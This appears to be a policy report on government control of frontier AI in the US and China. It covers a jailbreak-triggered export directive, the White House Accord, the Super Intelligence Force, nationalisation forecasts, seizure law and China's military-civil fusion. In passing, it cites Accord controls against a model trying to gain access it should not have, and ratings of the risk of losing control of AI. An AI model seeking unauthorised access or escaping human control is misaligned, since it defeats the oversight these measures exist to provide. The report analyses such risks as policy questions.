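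Other critics questioned whether the directive served national security. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the Trump administration, wrote in an X post cited by Kahn that he could not tell whether it was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution. He found it odd to ban Britons from using the best American models while favouring sales of advanced chips to China. Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, expected the directive to drive Chinese-born researchers out of American companies.

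It is unclear from the public record whether officials were punishing Anthropic. There is some reason to suspect it, because the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court. But the jailbreak was real, and the controls lasted only 18 days. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks government measures, relies on Anthropic's posts for the start and end of the directive. The government's detailed evidence would show more about its motives, and so would its reasons for approving Mythos 5 for some organisations four days before clearing Fable 5.

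### What changed in return

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the end of the licence requirement along with three promises from Anthropic. According to The Next Web, the company would look for and fix security weaknesses, report malicious use to officials, and help write standards for later models.

Anthropic committed to giving officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will tell officials about serious jailbreaks and share its reports on attackers with them before publication. It will also provide computing power for government testing and research, and work with other developers on a common standard. Some of these commitments continued work that had begun nearly two years earlier.

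Anthropic also worked closely with the government to train a new classifier. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it blocks harmless programming requests more often too. Government pressure therefore changed how the product behaved for every customer, but not the underlying model.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic began to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. A jailbreak would score higher if it:

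- gave the attacker abilities that existing tools lack
- worked for many kinds of attack
- took little effort to turn into a real attack
- was easy for other people to find

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first test. If officials and developers had already agreed on such a scale, they could have argued about the technique's score instead of whether to shut down the model.

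Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. The June order had not created a power to approve models, but export law had supplied one for these two.

The government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI restricted access for two weeks, although this time the government issued no public directive. De Mooy notes that nobody has published the criteria for choosing the organisations that got early access.

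### The White House Accord

In September the administration gave companies the main responsibility for supervising themselves. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists the four layers of control that the companies promised to adopt:

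- technical controls during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and attempts by a model to gain access it should not have
- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor

The Accord affects development more directly than the June order does, because its controls apply while a company is training a model. But no government agency runs any of the four layers, and the companies face no legal penalty for breaking their promises. The signatories say only that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them.

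The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This could be legally risky, since competitors are not normally allowed to agree to hold back their products. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leader is Jay Clayton, who oversees the country's intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon; Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

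Wiles, Vice President JD Vance and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Outside participants include the investor David Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The Force is to consult companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

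The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the deadline is 1 February 2027. The Force will also review how the government learns of hacks and other incidents, and recommend ways to respond better under existing legal powers. Its charter treats industry as the main manager of risk. Officials can extend the Force's work or transfer its functions to a permanent agency. A transfer would be a clearer sign of lasting centralisation than another report.

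Intelligence agencies have sought a larger part in evaluating advanced models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. Clayton's appointment fits that effort. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* complains that Trump has not said what powers the Force will have. Clayton expects oversight to develop through discussion, as it did for risk models in finance. He also argues that "the risk of not being first is high", because rivals would then have the best models. This security argument favours releasing models quickly, so giving an intelligence chief more influence need not lead to tighter controls.

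The Justice Department has set up a Super Intelligence task force under a memorandum dated 13 October and made public on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open AI investigations or bring charges. This moves some decisions from local prosecutors' offices to Washington, but gives the department no say over model releases. In late November the president said the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make "Super Intelligence" the mandatory term for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*.

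### When a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory

Developers find it hard to refuse a request from a government that can shut down their product. De Mooy thinks they have probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

If a new model would earn $10 million a day, waiting 30 days for government testing would cost the developer $300 million. An 18-day shutdown would cost $180 million in lost sales, so if that were the only loss, even a certain shutdown would be cheaper than waiting. But if a shutdown also cost $1 billion because customers left and investors lost confidence, the total would be $1.18 billion. The developer should then wait if refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than about 25 percentage points. If testing overlapped with other preparations and delayed the release by only five days, waiting would cost $50 million, and an increase of just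 over 4 points would be enough to justify it.

A government can therefore make a voluntary scheme nearly compulsory without shutting down many models, if the delay does developers little harm and the possible punishment is severe and hard to predict. The June directive increased both the expected harm from punishment and the uncertainty about it. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing earlier that month, and Kahn noted that the directive might deter investors.

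OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's promise of earlier access both fit this explanation. Pressure can also come from customers and business partners, whom Austin and Barsky expect to favour companies that take part, and from widely used voluntary standards, which Ropes & Gray expect to become the normal measure of responsible conduct.

There is also good evidence against calling the scheme compulsory. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April, before the order existed, so a developer may delay a dangerous model for its own reasons. Early testing can help a company find faults before its customers do. The Fable directive was not a punishment for refusing to cooperate, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for weeks before the launch. That cooperation did not protect Anthropic from a shutdown, which gives other developers less reason to take part.

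The clearest test of whether the scheme is voluntary would come if a developer refused to share a covered model and released it anyway. If officials did nothing, the scheme would be voluntary in practice as well as in law. If they used export controls without identifying a particular danger, they would have created the licensing requirement that the order says it does not create. Because of secrecy, however, the public might never learn that the developer had refused.

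The scheme also rests on a narrower power than a true licence would. Export law restricts foreigners' access, and it stopped Americans from using Fable only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. A developer that checked its customers' nationality could keep serving Americans during the next directive, but it would have to ask millions of people for identity documents. The government would then need another law to keep a model off the domestic market.

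## Will governments take over frontier AI development itself?

By early December 2026 the US government had bought frontier models, tested them, shut one developer out of defence work and briefly restricted access to that developer's newest products. It had not taken charge of training a model. Two forecasts from 2024 differ on whether it will. One predicts a national project under government command, and the other predicts that companies will stay private while the government slowly gains more power over them.

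### The forecast of a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of a government takeover in June 2024, in "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. He also expected superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) to follow soon after AGI and to decide wars.

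Aschenbrenner expects the US government to change course abruptly on AI, much as it did on Covid, once scientists and officials agree that AGI is close. In early 2020, American officials went within weeks from playing down the virus to closing much of the country, and Congress spent more than a tenth of national output. An AI that hacks critical systems on its own could prompt the shift, as could the discovery that Chinese spies had infiltrated the leading companies.

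In Aschenbrenner's forecast, the government would not have to own anything. He compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of AI developers, cloud companies and the state. The developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could pursue civilian uses once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing went on to build airliners after making bombers.

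In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* made 32 recommendations, the first of which was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Agencies would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings for defence orders.

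The recommendation leaves open who would own the finished model or decide how to use it. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, including Aaron Friedberg, who argues in his history of the Cold War that American resistance to central planning protected the economy. That view is easier to reconcile with a programme of contracts than with a state laboratory.

### The forecast against events

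In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compared the predictions with the situation on 21 May 2026. Most of the technical predictions he examined had come true or were on course to, while most of the political ones had not come true or the opposite had happened. For example, the United States had loosened its export controls. The table gives the current status of the political predictions.

| What Aschenbrenner expected | Position in early December 2026 |
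|---|---|
| The leading developers merge | They still compete, though they signed the September Accord together |
| Congress provides trillions for chips and power | Private companies pay for nearly all of it |
| The core researchers move to a secure site | No public sign of this |
| Democracies form a coalition to build AGI | None exists |
| Security agencies become closely involved | Partly: the NSA assesses models' cyber skills, and the director of national intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force |

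Aschenbrenner wrote that the project would be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. Those dates have not passed, so Dubach rightly calls his own verdict provisional. But some of the shocks that were supposed to set off the project have arguably happened, such as the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview and the theft of Google's AI secrets to benefit China. Officials responded with a voluntary testing scheme and an 18-day export directive, a much smaller reaction than Aschenbrenner predicted.

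The phrase "some form of" also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. The Pentagon already has contracts with several developers, and a generous reader could call those contracts a project. A stricter test is whether the government chooses what the companies train and who gets the result, and it doesn't yet do either.

Some developers now want the government to have more power over training. On 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed letting officials block training runs as well as releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. His plan would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with such rules and small ones cannot. If Congress adopted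 the plan, the government would gain control over development without a merger or a national laboratory.

Executives have also discussed a merger, though not one under the Pentagon. Sam Altman of OpenAI described three possible futures to his staff in autumn 2026, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a report by The Information. In the first, an international agency inspects developers, as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. In the second, the large laboratories join a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and that body supplies models to its member countries. In the third, one developer grows rich enough through self-improving AI to stop supplying computing power to everyone else.

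### The rival forecast

Other forecasters argued in 2024 that soft nationalisation was more likely than a national project. They expected officials to fear that a takeover would remove the competition that had put American companies ahead. Several frontier models also belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, which have built them into search engines, office software and cloud services. Separating Google's AI laboratory from the rest of the company would be very difficult, both legally and practically. Above all, the forecasters thought the government could get most of the security it wanted from milder measures.

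They listed thirteen groups of measures, or policy levers. The table shows which of them the US government has used.

| Group | Examples | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Monitoring, inspections, officials inside companies | Voluntary testing before release |
| Management | Board seats, approval of executives | None |
| Joint projects | Contracts, partnerships, a national AI agency | Contracts and partnerships |
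| Limits on development | Reports on training runs, licences, bans | Reporting duty from October 2023 to January 2025 |
| Limits on customers | Identity checks, bans on foreign users | Export directive of June 2026, for 18 days |
| Limits on use | Licences for risky uses | None; the Pentagon has pressed developers to remove limits |
| Compute | Chip registers, export controls, quotas | Export controls on chips |
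| Personnel | Security clearances, travel limits | Clearances for classified work |
| Research secrecy | Classification, state ownership of inventions | A rule on exporting model weights, rescinded in May 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | Compulsory standards and audits | Mainly through contracts |
| Containment | Isolated testing, off switches | Voluntary promises in the September Accord |
| Shareholding | Minority stakes, full purchase | Discussed, but no stake in a frontier developer |
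| Profits and tax | Special taxes, capped returns | None |

Officials have mostly used contracts and controls on foreigners' access. They have barely intervened in ownership, management or what companies train. So far, this fits the soft nationalisation forecast better than Aschenbrenner's.

The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the list includes kinds of contracts and oversight that governments use in most industries. Unless forecasters say in advance how many levers count as soft nationalisation, almost any outcome short of a full takeover will seem to confirm their forecast. They also expected control to grow step by step as security worries increased, but it shrank in 2025, when the Trump administration ended the reporting duty and the rule on model weights.

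The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (mid-2026) describes nationalisation as a series of steps. The government first learns what companies are doing, then sets conditions for training or release, then brings the companies into classified work and directs some of their capacity. The government considers seizure only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs. The article concludes that soft nationalisation is "already underway" and that the most likely result resembles the defence industry, with private owners who depend on the state.

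The Cairo Review names four events that could speed this up:

- a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, for example in biology
- officials learn about a major training run too late
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models
- a rival makes a breakthrough

The Pentagon's use of Claude in Iran in 2026 showed that the military depended on it to some extent, but officials dealt with this by finding other suppliers. A government would have a stronger reason to take over frontier AI development if only one company had a model the military needed.

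### Would one project be better protected?

Supporters of a single project usually begin with the risk that model weights will be stolen. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing them. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is enough to justify the project. He wants strict vetting, constant monitoring of the core researchers and physical protection for data centres, which he doubts a private company could provide.

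This is a strong case for government help with security but a weaker one for merging companies. Counter-intelligence officers could protect four companies, though this would cost more than protecting one. A single project would have fewer places to guard, but it would hold everything a spy wanted. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy.

A new government project would also inherit the industry's weaknesses. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that Chinese sabotage or spying devices could already be inside components that American data centres depend on. Switching to domestic suppliers would take years.

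### Would it end the race?

Competing companies have a commercial reason to release models before they finish testing them. A single project could spend three months on safety without losing customers to a rival, and it could also pool the companies' chips.

Suppose three developers have equal computing power, and the computing power used to train the leading model grows fourfold each year. Merging the developers would triple the computing power available for one training run. A single developer would reach that level in about nine and a half months (0.79 years, since 4^0.79 ≈ 3), so the merger would save that much time, once. If moving and vetting staff and joining incompatible systems delayed work by more than that, the merged project would end up behind where the separate companies would have been.

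The race between countries might get worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers in racing to AGI: the other side may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. War becomes more likely partly because governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles. Each government might overestimate its own strength, or fear that its rival will soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces. According to the paper, China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, an American crash programme to get there first could provoke China into racing.

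Aschenbrenner would reply that China can steal or copy American work whether or not Washington announces a national project, so holding back offers little protection. But his argument depends on the United States keeping its lead, and announcing one would give Chinese leaders a reason to spend more on catching up.

Barnett and Scher compare a national project with today's light regulation. They rate the risk of misuse by criminals or terrorists as low under a national project, because one project could keep its models from spreading, and high under light regulation. They rate the risk of war as high under the project and medium under light regulation, and the risk of losing control of the AI as high under both. These ratings are their own judgements, and they favour an international halt over either option. Still, the ratings identify the trade-off well. Centralisation helps most with dangers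 that come from many people having a model, but it may increase the risk of war.

### Who would be responsible?

Aschenbrenner finds it absurd that a chief executive, who answers to a board and shareholders, might control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Democratic governments already have courts, laws and officers who can refuse illegal orders. OpenAI's special governance arrangements, by contrast, broke down within days when its board dismissed Altman in 2023. A national project would at least make clear who had authorised a dangerous training run.

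The opposite worry is that a single project would put too much power in too few hands. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, calls the overall answer very unclear but tentatively opposes centralisation, mainly for this reason. Several companies can check one another, and courts, legislators and the public can get advice from a model that the executive does not control. Those checks would weaken if the only project with the best AI belonged to a government that also had an army. Hadshar and Davidson were unsure about the other arguments. Centralising would reduce racing among Western companies but might speed up the race with China, and it could make security better or worse.

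Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether governments should centralise AI development, but asks how to make a centralised project safer. She proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or forbid the training of each new model. Staff could report dangers through a protected channel and trigger an emergency pause. A rapid warning system, modelled on a network that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959, would alert the president. In its first year, that network cut the time for urgent reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

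A board with power over training would be a much stronger check than anything in the September Accord. But it would work only if the president could not dismiss its members for disagreeing, and presidents have recently claimed wide powers to remove officials. A single project is safest with independent oversight, but Aschenbrenner expects an emergency to bring the project about, and oversight would be hardest to arrange then.

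Some people want public control of AI companies for reasons other than defence. Ackerman wants to nationalise them partly to protect jobs and freedom from the companies' owners. Nationalisation would address his complaint about oligarchs, but the Pentagon might have the strongest claim of any agency to run the nationalised companies.

### The Genesis Mission

The closest thing to a public AI project in the United States is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy leads it, with the supercomputers and scientific data of its 17 national laboratories. The mission aims to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, using AI models and robotic laboratories that help researchers design materials, study fusion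 or plan experiments.

The order did not come with its own budget. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million for early work, less than 0.05 per cent of what the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. The department also signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

The mission's computing plans are larger than one would expect from its budget, because companies share the cost. In October 2025 the department, Nvidia and Oracle announced Solstice, a machine due to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. xAI's first large data centre in Memphis had about as many chips, of an older type, in 2024. A machine of that size could train a capable general-purpose model, but probably not the best one available by the time Solstice was ready.

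The Genesis Mission order asks for models specialised in scientific fields, not a general-purpose frontier model, and the Department of Energy can use its partners' products for general work. The mission therefore makes the state a larger customer and a more capable user of AI, but it does not replace the frontier developers. It could still give officials public employees who know how to run large AI systems, whom they would need for a takeover.

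The 2027 defence request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, over 140 times the amount first announced for the mission. This would matter much more if Congress approved it, because the government would own enough computing power to train its own frontier models. It would then mainly lack people who had trained such models before.

### Seizing radio and telephones

The US government has taken over communications companies before. The Radio Act of 1912 let the president close or take over private radio stations in wartime, with compensation for the owners. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, President Woodrow Wilson gave the navy control of commercial stations and closed amateur ones.

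Each radio company held patents that the others needed, so none could lawfully build the best possible radio. The navy also told manufacturers to use whatever designs worked and promised to deal with the patent claims. A merged AI project could similarly combine methods that companies now hide from one another.

After the war the navy secretary, Josephus Daniels, asked Congress for a permanent naval monopoly. Congress refused, and the commercial stations went back to their owners in 1920. But the navy did not want Marconi, a British company, to dominate American radio, so it encouraged General Electric to buy Marconi's American business and form the Radio Corporation of America in 1919. The government thus kept some influence over who owned the industry. Foreigners could hold no more than 20 per cent of the new company's shares, and a naval officer attended its board meetings.

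Congress authorised a government takeover of the telephone network in July 1918, and the Post Office controlled it from August until the end of July 1919. The companies' managers kept running the network under a contract that protected payments to investors, while customers' charges rose. Government control began little more than three months before the war ended and continued for more than eight months afterwards.

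These takeovers show that a government can take formal control while changing little about daily work. They also involved existing networks that needed steady operation, so the government did not have to invent better technology every few months to keep up with a rival.

### What the president can do alone

Wilson had authority from Congress in both cases, but President Harry Truman had none when he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952. A strike was about to stop production during the Korean War. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The government returned the mills to their owners, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

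Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and he found it in neither. Courts now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress was silent and weakest when the action went against its wishes. In 1947, Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and decided against it.

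A president who ordered troops into a developer's offices would probably lose in court on the same grounds. The president could instead invoke the plant-seizure power in the 1948 draft law, or a successor to the old radio law that covers communications facilities in war or under threat of war. A court would have to decide whether either law covers AI.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes how the government could take over frontier AI development without seizing a company. The president might use the power to allocate materials and facilities under the Defense Production Act, and direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would keep their shares and offices but lose their main business. She notes that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without support from Congress or the courts.

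A new law would remove much of the legal doubt about a government takeover. Congress can act quickly when it is frightened, as it did in 2020, so *Youngstown* protects companies mainly from a president acting alone.

### What it would cost

Congress could authorise a takeover, but the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for private property it takes for public use, which usually means the market value. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at its stock market debut. At that value, 51 per cent of the shares would cost $765 billion. The whole company would cost about 1.4 times the amount in the Senate's main defence spending bill for 2027, and buying it would not give the government ownership of OpenAI or Google.

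The government would also have to pay for intangible assets. During the Second World War the army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the owner deserved compensation for lost customers as well as rent for the building. In 1984, in a case about Monsanto's pesticide data, the court held that trade secrets can count as property. A developer could use both rulings to claim compensation for its model weights, training methods and lost business.

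A smaller taking might cost the government much less. If officials took one copy of a model for military use, the company would keep the original and its civilian customers. A judge would then have to price the copy without an open market to refer to.

Governments seldom have to compensate a company for rules that only reduce its value, so officials have a strong financial reason to prefer licences, testing and export controls to ownership. They could also buy a minority stake. According to The Cairo Review, Trump showed interest in public stakes in leading AI companies in June 2026. The US government had acquired about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel in August 2025 for $8.9 billion, most of it grants it had already promised. The same share of Anthropic would cost $150 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and a passive holding like the one in Intel would not give the government the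 right to direct how the company trains its models.

### What the state would own if the staff left

The US government could lawfully take over an AI developer and pay its shareholders, yet still lose the researchers it needs. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, so researchers could resign immediately unless Congress drafted them.

| Asset | What the state would get | Use without the staff |
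|---|---|---|
| Finished weights | A working model | High at first, but rivals may pass it within months |
| Chips and data centres | Whatever the developer owns | High, because another team can use them |
| Code, data and records | A full copy | Depends on finding people who understand them |
| Customers | Existing contracts | Falls if the product stops improving |
| Unwritten know-how | Very little | None |

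If a government bought a frontier AI developer, many of the chips the developer uses would not be included. Taking over Anthropic, for example, would give the government the company's contracts with Amazon, Google and other suppliers, but not their data centres. The government would have to keep paying these suppliers or seize their property too.

Unwritten know-how matters because there is no dependable recipe for a leading model. jhallard says researchers often get results they cannot explain, and that a few specialists can make the difference between a leading laboratory and an average one. Meta hired top researchers from its competitors with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still failed to catch up. If money and talented individuals were not enough for Meta, a government that had just lost the original team would face a harder task.

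Some staff would have reasons to stay. Many are foreigners whose right to work in the United States depends on a visa, and jhallard expects officials to use this as leverage. Others might welcome government control. Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones. These employees might work for a public project that promised to slow down, but Aschenbrenner's project would have to move fast enough to beat China.

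American developers would need to recover quickly from a government takeover to keep their lead over Chinese developers. jhallard put that lead at about seven months in early 2026. If a takeover stopped American progress for four months while Chinese developers continued at the same speed, more than half of that lead would be gone.

The staff's bargaining power may not last, because every leading developer is trying to automate its own research. jhallard contrasts a laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one in which 15 executives supervise mostly automated work. The second would be much easier to control, since a government can replace executives or threaten them with prosecution. Officials who waited might get a laboratory that could keep working even if its staff quit. But nobody knows whether AI can replace the last few dozen researchers, and a government that feared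 a rival's breakthrough might not wait to find out.

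## Do other countries follow the same course?

Military danger alone is not enough to make governments take control of frontier AI. Ukraine and Israel face more of it than the United States but have not taken more control, and both rely heavily on models and cloud services from American companies. China has not fought a major war since 1979, yet it restricts foreign travel by AI researchers at private companies and has ordered an American firm to give up a start-up with Chinese founders.

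The United States has a powerful rival, a volunteer army and most of the leading developers, so American evidence alone can't show why government control grows. Other countries combine these features differently. China has strong developers and a one-party government. Israel, Ukraine and South Korea are democracies with conscription, while France and the United Kingdom rely on volunteers.

### The Chinese army as a customer

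China is preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, in which it might fight the United States. Its citizens have a legal duty to serve in the armed forces or militia, according to China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020), but the People's Liberation Army fills most of its ranks with volunteers. Chinese factories still produce mainly for civilian customers. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI build models close to the frontier, and the state owns none of them.

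The government tries to draw on such companies through military-civil fusion, a strategy for opening defence work to civilian firms and universities and moving technology between the military and civilian sectors. Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence policy. To see who supplies the PLA, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that it awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two of these contracts, 243 were "non-traditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership.

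| Type of supplier | Recorded value of contracts | Average contract | Share of bids that won |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Non-traditional vendors | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |

Non-traditional vendors won the most contracts, 764, but only about a quarter of the recorded money. Eleven of the fifteen most successful suppliers were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence ties. The similar success rates suggest that private firms can compete, but each notice lists only the three strongest bidders, so the figures exclude firms that ranked lower.

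The notices give only a partial view of Chinese military AI, because they exclude classified work and about a quarter list no price. The recorded prices total $535.5 million over two years, less than three times the maximum value of Anthropic's single Pentagon contract. Ownership is also hard to establish. The most successful non-traditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, was once a subsidiary of iFlytek, which has helped build state surveillance systems. iFlytek executives were behind the group that took over iFlytek Digital. McFaul and colleagues say they cannot tell whether military-civil fusion caused the newer firms' success.

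*China's Military AI Wish List*, from Georgetown University's CSET, notes that the PLA describes sensitive needs in surprising detail in its public requests, probably to attract commercial suppliers. The PLA would have less reason to advertise these needs if it could compel companies to meet them.

The PLA can also use a frontier model without its developer's help if the developer has published the weights. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies other than DeepSeek won most of the contracts. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, whose computing equipment mainly uses Huawei chips. Some PLA researchers doubt that the models are ready, reporting that the largest are too big for small drones and that a smaller one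 sometimes assigns targets too aggressively.

DeepSeek's original licence for its V3 model, published in December 2024, prohibited military use. A month later it released R1 under a licence with no such limit. The PLA therefore had no need for a dispute like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. An unnamed American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services, but gave no public proof. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in military work, and contrasts them with Anthropic and OpenAI.

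### What Chinese law allows

China's revised National Defence Mobilisation Law took effect on 1 October 2026. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing Is Preparing a Legal Framework for Mobilizing Resources* (2026) reports that leaders can now mobilise the country to protect its unity, security and development interests, as well as its sovereignty and territory. A serious trade embargo, including one on chips, could count as a threat to "development interests".

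CPPR, an Indian think tank, notes that companies and citizens must prepare in peacetime. If official reserves run short during a mobilisation, county governments and higher authorities can requisition civilian property. Datenna (2026), a company that sells intelligence on Chinese firms, highlights new articles on collecting data for mobilisation and using emerging technologies. Jamestown Foundation's *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* explains that such a system would depend on the institutes and companies that build and run the digital infrastructure. A cloud provider could therefore have duties long before a war.

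Thorne (2024) described the administrative procedure for requisition to an American congressional commission before the revision. The military submits a request, the government sends an order to the owner, and the authorities pay compensation if the owner's property is damaged or the owner loses money directly. With some exceptions, the PLA can request any public or private resource.

China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work. Read literally, the law would let an agency ask Alibaba for the weights of an unreleased model. No such demand has become public, but one could have been made in secret.

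Both laws may change practice less than their wording suggests. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* concludes that the 2017 law wrote down existing practice and added new principles. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* describes a wider habit of using national laws to standardise what local officials already do. Richter and Wang (2025), in *China's Transition to a War-Oriented National Defense Mobilization System*, explain that the mobilisation system began as preparation for a "people's war", shifted towards economic development in the mid to late 2000s, and is now turning back towards war.

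These laws alone do not show that China controls its AI companies more than other governments control theirs. The American president also has powers to demand priority for government orders and to take over plants, but has not used them against a frontier developer. It is fairer to compare the two countries' laws separately from what each government has done.

### What Beijing has done

China's clearest actions have been restrictions on travel by AI staff. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval for any foreign trip. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials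 chose them for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer.

In September 2026 officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both articles rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and nobody has published the number of people affected. Formal rules are easier to confirm, and The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that from 15 September the authorities could stop anyone they considered a danger to industrial or technological security from leaving China.

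These travel limits help the Chinese state keep the kind of unwritten know-how that the US government might lose if it took over an AI lab. An engineer who cannot go abroad can still resign, but cannot take that knowledge to a foreign rival. The limits may also backfire, because they give ambitious young engineers a reason to leave China before they become important enough to need permission.

China has also blocked foreign ownership. Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, closed its Chinese offices in July 2025 and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it in December for more than $2 billion. Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that regulators called the two founders to Beijing in March 2026 and then barred them from leaving. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, ordered the parties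 to undo the sale.

China banned Meta's acquisition of Manus, a Singaporean business, and claimed authority over it because the original company in Beijing still existed, according to Mint's *China Bans Meta's Acquisition of Manus on National Security Grounds*. The ban worked at least in part, as Telecompaper's *Manus to separate from Meta following China adjudication* reports that Manus began separating from Meta in August. Manus was not a frontier developer and built its agent largely on other companies' models, so Beijing seems to have been protecting staff and technical knowledge more than any particular model.

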